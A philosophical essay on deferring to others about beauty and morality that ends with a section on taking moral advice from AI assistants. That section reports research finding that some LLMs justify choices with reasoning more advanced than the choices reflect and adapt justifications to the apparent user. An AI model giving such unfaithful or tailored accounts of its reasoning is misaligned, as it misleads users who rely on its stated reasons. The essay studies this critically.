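One possibility is that M and B are two ways of thinking about the same fact. A child can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H2O in it. Similarly, Tim might know that the album merits being found beautiful without thinking of it as beautiful, because thinking of it that way involves hearing it in a certain way. But once the child learns that water is H2O, she can conclude that there is H2O in the glass. Tim could likewise conclude that the album is beautiful as soon as somebody explained sensibility theory to him. Pessimism would then be true only of people who didn't know the theory, which would be strange.

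One could also use "judgement" for a state that includes the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus hold a view of this kind. They think aesthetic judgements are typically states of appreciation but are beliefs in some non-standard cases, and that people can legitimately form such beliefs on testimony. Tim could then believe that the album is beautiful without making an aesthetic judgement in the full sense.

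Fileva's comparison shows how little this would give the pessimist. In a narrow sense of "perceptual judgement", a person makes one only if she relies on her own senses. A woman who believes it is raining because her husband told her so hasn't made a perceptual judgement in this sense, but she still believes it is raining, and nothing is wrong with her belief. If Tim's position is like hers, Budd was right about it.

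The remaining option is a norm that forbids Tim to conclude B even though he could know it. This is the unusability view, which can be combined with the second reading. But the norm would then explain what Nguyen wanted the distinction between merit and beauty to explain. It would also need a justification, since it lets people accept M on trust but not B, even though the two are true in exactly the same circumstances.

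### Beauty relative to a judge

Someone who prefers the first reading can make it less strange by saying that what counts as beautiful varies from person to person. Watkins and Shelley (2012), in *Response-Dependence about Aesthetic Value*, say the dominant view is that aesthetic value depends on responses, which leaves open whose responses count. Kölbel (2016), in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, lets each judge's responses count for that judge. On his account, Tim is correct to call something tasty if and only if it is disposed to give him gustatory pleasure under favourable conditions, such as being awake, sober and not depressed. Peaches may therefore be tastier than strawberries for Tim but not for Jane. Kölbel proposes to treat all aesthetic concepts, including beauty, in this way. Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, presents the idea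 as a generalization of response-dependence, which usually assumes that all normal observers respond alike.

If Kölbel is right, Tim can deny that the album is beautiful without contradicting Jane in any way that makes one of them wrong. His account includes no requirement of merit, but Nguyen could add one. Let D be the claim that the album is disposed to make Tim find it beautiful under favourable conditions. Then:

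Tim is correct to call the album beautiful if and only if (M and D)

This improves on the first reading because D, unlike F, can be true before Tim has heard the album. An art student who has never seen *Irises* may be sure that it merits the response but unsure whether she is disposed to give it. She should suspend judgement, or say that the painting is probably beautiful, as Nguyen recommends. If favourable conditions also include having enough musical experience, even Tim can suspend judgement for a while, since he doesn't know how he would respond after hearing more late Coltrane.

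The improvement creates a problem, because other people can provide evidence about D. If Jane's responses have matched Tim's for twenty years, her enthusiasm is good evidence that he will respond too. With enough such evidence, he could know both M and D before hearing the album, and so know that it was beautiful. This version explains why second-hand verdicts are often uncertain, but it gives no reason in principle to refuse them.

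Relativising beauty also makes it harder to explain why people should take disagreement seriously. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, describe Mary, who loves avant-garde fashion and buys a felt hat decorated with velvet aubergines. In one version, her traditionalist friend Ann calls it ugly. In another, all of Mary's avant-garde friends do. In a third, fashion experts unanimously name it the ugliest hat of the year. Simion and Kelp think Mary should be less confident that the hat is pretty in the second and third versions than in the first. They argue that relativists can't explain this, because if the hat only has to be pretty by Mary's standards, its ugliness by other people's standards gives her no reason to think she is mistaken.

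A judge-relative account can explain the second version better than they allow. Mary's friends usually respond as she does, so their distaste, unlike Ann's, suggests that something has distorted her response, perhaps her excitement at finding the hat. The experts' case is harder for the account to explain, since Mary may not share their taste. A claim about merit would help here, because the experts' agreement could give her reason to doubt that the hat merits being found pretty, whatever her taste.

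Kölbel allows for experts in a different way. He notes that it would be odd to consult one about whether peaches are tastier than strawberries, but less odd to ask which curtain fabric will be more elegant. He thinks the difference comes from social norms that encourage people's tastes to converge on some matters, and that the concepts of tastiness and elegance are alike. Tim might then learn from Jane that he is expected to come to like the album. This is close to the normative account and raises the same question of whether people have any reason to converge on that album rather than another.

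### Expressivist versions

Expressivists think that someone who calls an album beautiful is expressing an attitude or feeling rather than describing a property of the album. They may be able to separate merit from beauty more easily than McDowell can, because they can say that claims about merit and claims about beauty express different states of mind.

Robson and Sinclair (2023), in *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism*, review several views of this kind. Allan Gibbard thinks that calling something beautiful expresses acceptance of a norm that favours appreciating it. Roger Scruton, on their reading, ties the judgement to an aesthetic experience the speaker is having at the time. An expressivist could use Gibbard's account for merit and something like Scruton's for beauty. Tim can then accept Jane's verdict on merit by adopting a norm on her advice, as he might adopt a rule about exercise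 on his doctor's. He can't come to judge the thing beautiful in the same way, because that requires a feeling that neither her advice nor an argument from the norm can give him.

Treating a judgement of beauty as only a present feeling leaves out too much. Tim still thinks an album is beautiful after he stops listening to it, and he can become less confident that it is. Most expressivists therefore want to say that judgements of beauty can be true, false, known or mistaken, even though they express feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once expressivists have recovered these notions, it is no longer clear why they should be pessimists. The inference from M to B may also hold again. If both "it merits being found beautiful" and "it is beautiful" can be true, it is hard to see how the first could be true and the second false.

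Robson and Sinclair discuss a related argument by Hopkins. Suppose Arthur thinks Holst's *The Planets* is beautiful, and several musicologists think it isn't. They are at least as competent as he is, and all of them have listened carefully. If someone must be at fault when people disagree about beauty, it is probably Arthur, so *The Planets* is probably not beautiful. Arthur would then have reached the musicologists' verdict just by learning what it was. Cain Todd avoids this by holding that nobody need be at fault, because a person who calls something beautiful is only inviting others to share her response. But if nobody is at fault, Arthur has no reason to doubt his judgement or to listen again, and Kant was surely right that disagreement can give him such a reason.

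Robson and Sinclair's solution appeals to the purpose of judging beauty. They suggest that the practice helps people find, explore and refine responses they can share, based on their own acquaintance with the objects. Suppose Arthur takes the musicologists' word and starts telling people that *The Planets* is overwrought. If someone asks him what makes it overwrought, or how other works avoid the same fault, he can only refer them to the musicologists. He can't help other people explore the response, so it makes sense for the practice to discourage judgements like his. But it also makes sense for him to listen again, because he might come to share the musicologists' response. Arthur or the musicologists can be at fault only relative to a community of response that they could both join. Since Arthur doesn't know whether they could, he knows only that one of them *may* be at fault, which gives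 him a reason to listen again without settling the verdict.

Robson and Sinclair don't discuss merit, but their explanation fits Nguyen's distinction well. If Arthur tells people that *The Planets* is said to deserve a particular response, he sends them to listen to it without pretending he can guide them. A museum director who hangs a Turner she can't appreciate gives visitors a chance to discover a response they can share. Second-hand claims about merit help the practice, to which second-hand verdicts on beauty contribute very little.

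This seems to be the best support for the distinction, and it doesn't depend on expressivism. Arthur would be just as unable to answer questions if judgements of beauty were ordinary beliefs. A sensibility theorist could therefore keep the second reading, grant that M and B are true together, and say that people hold back from B because of what they use such judgements for. She would have to give up Nguyen's claim that merit and beauty are two properties. She would also face the objection to Nguyen's argument from engagement that Arthur could quietly believe the musicologists and go on listening without harming the practice. Robson and Sinclair say only that anyone who accepts the norms they explain has a reason to find expressivism attractive, and they don't claim that these norms are genuine.

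In a footnote, Nguyen leaves open whether some form of expressivism could replace McDowell's theory. He says it would have to make sense of people who feel aesthetically inadequate and people who want an aesthetic education. Robson and Sinclair can explain why people want an education, because it gives them access to responses they could share. They can only partly explain the feeling of inadequacy. Nguyen's partner is sure that the failing is hers when Bergman doesn't move her, but on Robson and Sinclair's account she may just belong to a different community from Bergman's admirers.

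### What would decide between the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly over someone who has tried hard to respond to a work and failed, but still trusts the people who praise it.

| Account | What Tim learns from Jane | What follows about the album's beauty if he never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Budd | The album is beautiful. | He may know that it is beautiful, although he can't appreciate it. |
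| Normative | He ought to find it beautiful. | He shouldn't adopt a view on her word, but he is failing to respond as he ought. |
| Predictive | People are likely to enjoy it. | He has no reason to think that he is missing anything except pleasure. |
| Merit, with beauty requiring his response | It merits being found beautiful. | It isn't beautiful. |
| Merit, with beauty the same as merit | It merits being found beautiful. | He can infer that it is beautiful, unless a further norm forbids this. |
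| Merit, with beauty relative to the judge | It merits being found beautiful, and he may be disposed to respond. | It probably isn't beautiful for him, though it may be for Jane. |

These accounts rest largely on what philosophers find natural to say, so it would help to know whether other people agree. Experimental work by James Andow (2019), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that non-philosophers are more sceptical about both testimony and aesthetic judgement in general than most philosophers think appropriate. This is a problem for everyone who argues from the asymmetry. If people also doubt those who have seen *Irises* for themselves, their hesitation over the art student's belief may have little to do with testimony.

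Andow's result doesn't favour merit over Budd's single property, or either of them over the predictive account. To test these, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time. Participants could read about a museum director who can't respond to a painting, and then rate her remark that it is beautiful, that it is valuable, or that it deserves to be found beautiful. The painting, the experts and her excuse for not responding would have to stay the same, unlike in Nguyen's comparison between Jane's album and Picasso. If participants rated "beautiful" no worse than "valuable", his distinction would have little left to explain. The experimenter should also ask separately what the director may believe and what she may say, because Robson predicts that the answers will differ.

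Participants could also rate the remark "This painting deserves to be found beautiful, but it isn't beautiful." If most of them thought it contradictory, that would count against the view that beauty depends partly on the speaker's response. The study could test negative verdicts too. If participants were as unwilling to take "it isn't beautiful" on trust as "it is beautiful", neither reading of the merit account would match their reactions.

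Surveys are more relevant to Nguyen's proposal than to most philosophical theories, because he offers it only as a description of intuitions. They have less bearing on whether people ought to defer. Even if nearly everyone thought that Tim should not call the album beautiful, an optimist could reply that they were mistaken, and a pessimist would still need to explain what was wrong with inferring beauty from merit.

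## Whether the distinction holds for moral judgements

Nguyen designed his distinction between merit and beauty for art. To apply it to morality, we need a response that wrong acts can merit, and the obvious candidates are blame, guilt and resentment. The merit claim would then be that an act deserves one of these responses, and the verdict that it was wrong. If moral judgements worked like Nguyen's judgements of beauty, Eleanor could learn from her friend that eating meat merits guilt, but she couldn't call it wrong until she had felt some guilt herself.

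Ordinary speech doesn't support that restriction. It sounds strange for Tim to say that he knows the album is beautiful although he has felt nothing in years of listening, but it's natural for someone who has read the arguments about farming to say, "Eating meat is wrong, but I can't make myself feel guilty about it." Guy Fletcher's *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling* (2016) mentions a similar person, who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong but can't blame the people who do it. This person may be uncomfortable, but hasn't misused the word "wrong".

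Calling a remark cruel requires even less of the speaker. A teacher who hears one pupil mocking another's stammer may be too tired to feel anything and still be right to call the remark cruel. People who weren't there can also call it cruel. "What he said to her was cruel. Her sister told me" is an ordinary thing to say, whereas Fletcher's example "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke.

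Part of the difference is that "cruel" conveys more information than "wrong". Someone who hears that a remark was cruel can gather that it was hurtful and that the speaker either meant it to be or didn't care, whereas someone who hears only that it was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened. Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick and words like "wrong" thin. Fletcher leaves thick words aside because philosophers disagree about whether the factual part of such a word can be separated from the evaluation. The contrast between "cruel" and "wrong" supports Jones and Schroeter's view, in *Moral Expertise* (2016), that arguments against moral deference look stronger than they are because they concentrate on overall judgements about rightness.

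Moral judgements also count against Nguyen's explanation. On his account, people judging art are more reluctant to take a specific word like "graceful" on trust than a general one like "valuable". In morality the pattern is reversed, since people readily take a specific word like "cruel" on trust but not the general word "wrong". Their reluctance about "wrong" therefore probably has a different cause from their reluctance about "graceful".

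### If wrongness is merited blame

Suppose that an act is wrong if and only if it merits blame. A person with a good excuse may do something wrong without deserving blame, so we could amend the definition to say that a wrong act merits blame unless the person has an excuse. The claim that an act merits blame and the verdict that it is wrong then coincide, as the merit claim and the verdict do on the version of Nguyen's account that makes beauty the same as meriting a response. If Eleanor can learn from her friend that eating meat merits blame, she can learn that it is wrong.

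Only a proviso like Nguyen's could stop her, and it is harder to say what the proviso would require for moral judgements than for aesthetic ones. Anyone can have the response that a beautiful painting merits, but a wrong act merits guilt from the person who did it, resentment from the victim and blame from everyone else. A historian who finds that a medieval landlord cheated his tenants has no reason to feel guilty and was not cheated herself. She might feel some indignation on the tenants' behalf, but few people would require her to feel it before writing that he had wronged them.

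Nguyen sometimes writes as if beauty depended partly on the speaker's response. It would be alarming if moral wrongness did too, because a man who felt nothing about his own cruelty could then truthfully say that, as far as he was concerned, he had done nothing wrong. People can accept that a painting is beautiful for one viewer and not for another, but very few would accept that cruelty is wrong for one person and not for another.

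So if wrongness is merited blame, Nguyen's account makes us optimists about wrongness, in agreement with the No Difference Thesis. Erich Matthew Jones (2025) goes considerably further in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, arguing that we should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony, while admitting that many people will find it ridiculous. We can accept that Eleanor may believe her friend without going that far. She would still lack the understanding that Hills cares about, but this lack has nothing to do with merit.

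### If moral judgement includes feeling

There is again a gap between merit and verdict if a person hasn't fully judged an act wrong until she feels something about it. Fletcher's account allows for this. He doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains why moral deference is odd, partly because pure moral deference is so rare, and most people are unlikely to avoid it out of concern for their moral understanding.

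Fletcher wants cases in which the hearer's only basis for a moral belief is someone else's moral claim. In one, somebody says "my cousin did something immoral" and a third person interrupts before she can explain. In the other, a man who has thought carefully about the death penalty, and knows all the facts that his friend knows, comes to believe that it is wrong solely because she says so. Fletcher excludes cases in which the hearer uses moral testimony only as evidence about non-moral facts, which nobody finds troubling. Suppose two friends both believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them knows a lot about fish. When she says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and then draw the moral conclusion himself.

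Fletcher's explanation is that feelings such as anger, guilt and blame are at least difficult to form on someone's word alone. They respond to particular features of a person or an act, so the man who hears about the cousin has nothing to be angry about yet. They also seem justified to the person who has them, and they don't change easily on request. The man who used to accept the death penalty can't start blaming executioners just because his friend thinks he should. Similarly, Fletcher says, if we heard only that Colin is admirable, we might believe it, and even know it, but we wouldn't start admiring him.

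How much this matters depends on what a moral judgement is. If it is just a feeling, testimony can hardly produce one. If it combines a belief with a feeling, testimony can supply the belief. The hearer is then in roughly the same position as Nguyen's Tim, who accepts that executions merit blame but hasn't fully judged them wrong. Fletcher also considers a view on which a moral judgement is only a belief that some feeling is fitting. In that case, the hearer can reach the judgement by testimony and may even know it is true. He then lacks a feeling he believes he ought to have, and Fletcher thinks this clash is what strikes us as odd. This view is the optimistic answer with an explanation of our discomfort added.

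The person who argues herself into vegetarianism without ever feeling guilty is a problem for all three versions. She has the same mismatch between belief and feeling as someone who defers, and Fletcher admits that it can arise without deference. Yet she may give up meat for life, and it would be odd to say she hasn't really made up her mind. Similarly, people can judge Fileva's distant calamity terrible without feeling distressed. If nothing is wrong with these judgements, a missing feeling probably isn't what is wrong with Eleanor's.

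Forming feelings on trust may also be easier than Fletcher thinks. If a man's sister tells him only that her husband has done something unforgivable to her, he is likely to be angry before he hears what it was. Fletcher could reply that the brother is already imagining the details. That may be true, but people do this whenever they hear gossip, so purely borrowed moral judgements would then be very rare and much of the worry about them would disappear. Fletcher's account does better with "cruel". Hearing that a remark was cruel gives us something to be indignant about, which would help explain why we accept "cruel" on trust more readily than "wrong".

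### Accepting a norm on someone's word

A theory can treat moral judgements as attitudes without treating those attitudes as feelings. On Gibbard's view, to judge an act wrong is to accept a norm, roughly one that calls for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. Eleanor can accept such a norm about eating meat before she feels any guilt, just as someone can accept that he ought to get up earlier while still enjoying his lie-ins. Fletcher isn't sure whether any theory that treats moral judgements as attitudes rather than beliefs avoids the difficulty he raises about forming them on trust, but Gibbard's seems to.

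Gibbard writes that when someone else finds a norm independently credible and the conditions are right, "I must take that as favoring my own accepting the norm" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is plausible because when Eleanor thinks for herself, she gives some weight to the fact that a norm strikes her as credible, without any proof that her sense of these things is reliable. If her friend is just as thoughtful, it is hard to see why what strikes the friend as credible should have no weight.

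But "favoring" is a weak term. Gibbard's principle gives Eleanor a reason to listen to her friend, but that reason alone doesn't require her to adopt her friend's verdict. If most of her other friends find it credible that people may eat meat, their view counts too, and she has to decide whose judgement is best on this subject.

### Sexism that other people can see

Nguyen's example of a moral blind spot is a male chief executive who can't see the persistent sexism in his company but comes to accept women's reports of it. He bases this on Karen Jones's article *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, which centres on Peter, who lived in a co-operative house. Wiland (1999) retells the story in a review. Anyone moving in needed every member's approval, and several times some members rejected men they considered sexist. Peter was committed to opposing sexism but was not very good at recognising it. The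 others could sometimes get him to see it, but often he couldn't grasp their reasons. He thought it would be irresponsible just to trust them, and he moved out because he believed the vetoes were making the house's decisions unjust. Jones thinks he should have accepted the women's word.

The women offered Peter a verdict, that these men were sexist, and if he had believed them he could have said so without qualification. Likewise, the executive can tell his board that the company has a problem with sexism. His employees would probably be annoyed if he said only that he had it on good authority. By contrast, Nguyen's museum director has to avoid calling a Rococo painting beautiful, however much she trusts the experts. The sexism cases are good evidence against a moral version of the proviso, if "sexist" is a moral verdict.

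Wiland doubts that it is. Perhaps Peter learns only that an applicant treats men and women differently, and then applies his own principle that such treatment is unjust unless something special justifies it. He would then be relying on someone else for a fact but making the moral judgement himself. Jones (1999) replies that almost all our norms for dealing with one another vary with gender, as we notice when we can't tell whether somebody is a man or a woman. A general rule against treating the sexes differently would therefore rule out far too much. Peter needs help with the moral question of which differences are unjust.

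Jones has the stronger argument about Peter, because Peter mostly lacked the ability to recognise sexism. The executive's case is less clear. Women in his company may be telling him about remarks and missed promotions he had never heard of, so part of what he learns may be factual.

Wiland also thinks philosophers should pay more attention to moral advice, which concerns what to do, than to moral testimony, which concerns what to believe. He imagines Peter in another house, where the housemates decide on applicants by majority vote. A housemate he trusts says that an applicant seemed a bit sexist, though she can't be sure, and that it would be wisest to reject him. Peter votes against the applicant. Wiland argues that in the original case, Peter could have believed the women and still moved out because he preferred a house with different rules.

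Jones answers that Peter left only because he thought the decisions unjust, so he would have stayed if he had believed the women. She agrees that advice is different, and counts one of her own cases as advice, in which Chinese friends tell someone "You should join the political movement". But she treats advice as a kind of testimony, and usually a more demanding kind. To say what Peter should do, all things considered, a housemate has to know a lot about his other values, so advice is mainly appropriate between people who are close. But even a near stranger can tell Peter that a man is sexist. Even if Peter can't act on this for years, he has learned something about the world that may help him act well later.

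Driver (2013), in *Moral expertise*, holds that people are experts only in comparison with particular others and only within a particular domain. Peter's housemates can therefore be experts about sexism compared with him, even if they are no better than he is about euthanasia or lying. Driver also compares moral expertise to expertise in a language, and characterises it partly by automatic judgement. A native speaker can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. If the women recognise sexism in a similar way, they may be reliable but unable to give Peter reasons he can follow. Hopkins's Requirement would then prevent Peter from learning from them in the cases where he most needs to.

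Driver thinks that some disputes about moral expertise arise because philosophers confuse different kinds of it, which her subtitle lists as judgement, practice and analysis. A philosopher might define sexism very precisely and still overlook it in a meeting, so Peter should choose his informants by how well they judge. Their expertise doesn't yet show that he may defer to them. Fileva cites Driver's *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* (2006) for the view that moral deference undermines autonomy. A person could consistently hold that moral experts exist and that adults should still make up their own minds.

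### Museums, bedrooms and other people

Most moral decisions are public, like the choice of a painting for Nguyen's museum, because they affect others. When the executive changes how his company handles complaints, he does it for the women who work there, and his indignation matters as little as the museum director's enjoyment of the Turner. If he refused to act until he could see the sexism for himself, the women would continue to face it in the meantime. Similarly, if eating meat is wrong because of what it does to animals, Eleanor's guilt does not help them.

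However, the museum case is a poor guide to what we owe the people affected. If the experts are wrong about the Turner, the museum has wasted money and wall space, but if Peter's housemates are wrong about an applicant, an innocent man loses a home and perhaps his reputation. He could fairly ask why Peter voted against him, and "the others told me you were sexist" would be a weak answer.

This is a reason for Peter to be careful about whom he believes, but he doesn't have to feel or see the sexism himself. The women can explain the decision even if he can't. Jones and Schroeter argue in their 2014 paper that philosophers have underestimated second-hand moral reasons because they overlook how often people deliberate and decide together. Fileva draws nearly the opposite lesson from the shared character of morality, since she wants every adult to contribute their own judgement. In a house like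 his, Peter can do both by telling the meeting that he noticed nothing wrong and then voting with the women because he thinks they are better at noticing sexism.

Some moral matters, such as remorse, are much more like the bedroom. Suppose a man's friends convince him that what he said to his brother was cruel and that he ought to be sorry. He still can't be sorry just because they say he should be. If he then tells his brother how deeply he regrets it, he is like the rich man with the Turner, acting out a response he doesn't have. But while the rich man can take the painting down and forget about it, this man still owes his brother an apology and whatever amends are possible, whether or not he ever feels remorse.

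Forgiveness is private in a stronger sense, because only the injured person can give it. A woman's sister may tell her that the man who cheated her has changed and deserves to be forgiven. She may believe all of this and still resent him, and it would be strange for her to tell him, "I forgive you, because my sister says you deserve it." The comparison with beauty isn't exact here either. Someone who can't see the beauty of a great painting is missing something, but many people think that a victim who doesn't forgive has done nothing wrong and overlooked nothing. The woman can also take her sister's advice to stop demanding repayment, which is a part of forgiveness that doesn't require her feelings to change first.

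Personal ideals are closest to the bedroom case. Fletcher points out that most advice about how to live concerns the means to things we already want, as when a doctor explains how to get healthier. It is much odder to defer to the doctor about whether to give up athletic achievement for somewhat better health. A runner who accepted on trust that health mattered more, and stopped training while she still cared far more about racing, would be living by someone else's preferences where her own seem to matter most. Yet people do take up ideals partly on trust. A student may begin training as a nurse because someone she admires says it is a good way to spend a life, and come to care about the work only after doing it for a while. She is like Tim buying the album, except that she may need several years to find out whether she values what she chose. An ideal can also be bad for other people. If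 the runner neglects her children to train, she can't dismiss her friends' criticism by saying that nobody else can tell her what to care about.

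## Positions on deferring to AI systems about values

Eleanor and Peter relied on other people, but many people now put questions like theirs to AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies to users. Suppose Joan's father is 84, has fallen twice this winter and badly wants to stay in his own house. Joan works full time, lives an hour away and once promised her mother that she would never put him in a home. She asks an assistant, "Is it wrong to move my father into a care home?" It replies that the move isn't wrong, because he is no longer safe alone and she can't give him the care he needs.

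### Whether the reply is testimony

If a friend had said this to Joan, it would plainly be testimony, but the assistant's reply is harder to classify. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which is a state of mind. He thinks we should presume, at least for now, that AI systems have no states of mind, so on these definitions they can't testify. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It argues that readers mainly want to engage with the thinking that produced a text, and that LLM text in 2025 had no such thinking behind it. It concludes that people shouldn't share LLM text as if someone had written it.

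Some philosophers would rather change the definitions. Bell cites Ori Freiman, who coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald, who defines authority about a subject so that AI systems can have it. Bell would keep the existing definitions and treat AI systems *as if* they testified, much as scientists reason about one thing by using a model that resembles it in the relevant respects. He thinks new terms help little with the important questions, such as when to rely on a system, how to choose between two whose outputs conflict, and whether an output should replace our own reasons or be added to them.

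These questions arise whether or not the reply is testimony. We need to know when to rely on a thermometer, even though it has no intentions. If Joan believes, on the basis of the assistant's reply and without checking, that moving her father isn't wrong, she depends on the assistant much as Eleanor depends on her friend, and it is reasonable to call both cases deference. The main objections to Eleanor's belief also apply to Joan's. For example, Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, and that would still be true if her friend turned out to be a program.

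The difference matters more to optimists such as Wallbank and Robson, who value trust partly because it brings people closer. If the assistant has no mind, Joan can't insult it by checking its reply or grow closer to it by accepting the reply, so optimists lose one of their arguments.

### Deferring to the better judge

Proposals to defer to machines about morality are older than LLMs. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes an argument Dietrich made in 2001. He thought artificial agents would come to reason about morality far better than people do, because they could be impartial and take in all the relevant information. He concluded that people should let these agents multiply and eventually replace humanity. In 1995, Gips had suggested more modestly that machines free of human biases might guide human decisions.

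Savulescu and Maslen's adviser, proposed in 2015, leaves much more to the user, who starts by ranking her own values. The program recommends whatever fits them, and warns her when her physical state, her state of mind or her surroundings might be impairing her judgement. In a similar design by Giubilini and Savulescu, moral experts also set limits so that the program can't give immoral advice. The user of either program chooses her own values but defers to the program about what they require in a particular case. Landes and colleagues object that such a program helps only people who already have good values, since it never prompts users to question the values they entered.

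The essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, from the Cosmos Institute, opposes deference but collects four arguments for it. People care more about one identifiable victim than about many statistical ones, and they neglect the future. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They fail to act together on problems such as climate change, which a system might solve by steering everyone's choices. They also fall short of their own standards, for example by eating and drinking too much. If a system did better in all these respects, refusing to defer to it would start to look negligent.

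These arguments depend on evidence that a system judges better. People seem to like LLMs' moral advice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dillion and colleagues in which this advice can seem as good as professional ethicists' advice, or better. But readers can't check a moral verdict the way a driver checks her new muffler, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice is right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that good answers to moral problems don't show that a system has the understanding that normally lies behind moral judgement.

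The Cosmos Institute essay adds that the argument from human confusion undermines itself. If people have almost no idea what a good future would look like, they can hardly be confident that a system should aim at the highest expected value. They also cannot treat users' satisfaction as proof that deference works if the system has been shaping what those users want.

The best objection to deferring to AI applies even if the system is right. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) discusses decisions by people with special responsibilities, such as doctors and judges. She thinks a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it will do to the defendant's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. She thinks that handing the decision to a machine degrades the dignity of the defendant and the judge, even if human experts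 would have decided the same way. Her objection isn't mainly that nobody can take the blame for mistakes.

This is a strong reason not to let a system decide, but a weaker reason not to believe its conclusions. A judge could accept a reliable system's conclusion that a sentence was too harsh, and still think about the defendant's life, choose a lighter sentence and explain it to him in person. In practice, believing a system may be hard to separate from letting it decide. Susienka notes that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, was meant to be one tool among several but has often become the only one.

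### Using the reasons but not the authority

Landes and colleagues think a moral adviser should help people become better at morality, by which they mainly mean better motivated. They therefore distinguish learning from an authority from learning by inspiration. For example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window so she sees the rain herself. She learns the same thing either way, but she has to depend on his reliability only if he tells her, because when he points she can rely on her own eyes.

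Inspiration can work even when the source doesn't care about the truth. Sonja and Rahij have a running joke in which one tells the other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats." When Rahij makes the joke one day, Sonja knows he isn't serious, but she thinks back over her draft and realises she did make a mistake. She would have learned just as much if she had thought she heard the same words in meaningless noise from a speech program. So people can learn from an LLM's output without first settling whether it has beliefs or intentions, provided they can judge for themselves what the output brings to their attention.

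Landes and colleagues use the term "authority machine" for an AI system that gives users instructions to follow, such as ordering the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An "inspiration machine" might ask why someone would choose the pizza. It can also make assertions, as long as users treat them as something to think about. Landes and colleagues favour a "Socratic" adviser of the kind Lara and Deckers proposed, which mostly asks questions.

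Landes and colleagues worry that an authority machine would cause moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of use. People who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way, and Shannon Vallor argues that moral skills can fade similarly. Drivers might reasonably accept their loss because they have gained other skills, but Landes and colleagues don't think any gain in cooking or driving could make up for a lost ability to judge right and wrong. If the machine stopped working, its users would be no better at acting well than before they had it, and perhaps worse.

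The worry extends to practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for. In the Aristotelian tradition, people acquire it by making judgements and learning from how they turn out, and no memorised rule can replace this practice. Someone who asks an assistant how to handle every quarrel with her sister may handle each one well and still not learn how to deal with her sister. Ransom and Lord's worry about art critics is the same, but on a smaller scale. An assistant will answer questions about anything at any hour, whereas a critic has views on a few hundred films, so occasional deference to an assistant can more easily become a habit.

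People probably cannot use a source's reasons while giving it no authority at all. In an example from Landes and colleagues, Sonja laughs when Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she goes back and checks when Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, asks the same question. They conclude that an inspiration machine needs enough legitimacy for users to think its output worth considering. The user must therefore trust it about where to direct her attention, much as Nguyen's art student trusts her teacher about the curlicue.

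A more serious difficulty is that the reasons an assistant gives may have little to do with its answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 LLMs it examined justified their choices with a more advanced stage of moral reasoning than the choices reflected. The paper hypothesizes that models have learned the style of moral reasoning without the reasoning, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier evidence that models adapt their justifications to who the user seems to be.

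Landes and colleagues have a fair reply, since a good argument is still good if the speaker doesn't understand it. But this covers only the reasons the AI states. If an assistant gives Joan three sound reasons for moving her father and omits the best reason against it, she can check all three and still reach the wrong conclusion. She may also have to take their factual claims on trust. Landes and colleagues' approach also offers little to someone like Peter, who couldn't follow his housemates' reasons even though their judgement was better than his.

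### Weighing the output with other evidence

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how much an AI system's output should count once we have good evidence that the system is more reliable than we are. He starts from Linda Zagzebski's view that a human authority's judgement should replace our own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this view is based on track records.

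Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a user gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They should disagree on about 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. If the user always follows the system, she scores 90. If she keeps her own answer on a random half of the disagreements, she scores about 80. Any compromise of this sort seems to make her less accurate than always following the system.

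The argument fails if she can sometimes tell when the system has missed something. Suppose she overrules it on four of the seven questions where she is right, and on only two of the 27 where she is wrong. She then scores 92, higher than the system. Lange thinks people are especially tempted to give up this advantage when the system is an AI. Because the system is usually right and its workings are hidden, users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. It also doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might.

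Lange therefore wants users to treat an output as one reason among others. In his more exact statement, a user defers by default but holds back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

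This is closer to deference with exceptions than to weighing, since a user who finds none of the four accepts the output. She still has to watch for them, and Lange thinks this helps doctors and other experts keep the skills they need to spot a system's mistakes.

One could ask more of people by having them reason through a question as well as they can before comparing their answer with the system's. If the answers differed, they would assume they had probably made a mistake and try to find it. They would get practice in judging and still benefit from the system's greater accuracy. If the system is better on every subject, the extra work does little to improve the answers, so it needs another justification, such as maintaining practical wisdom.

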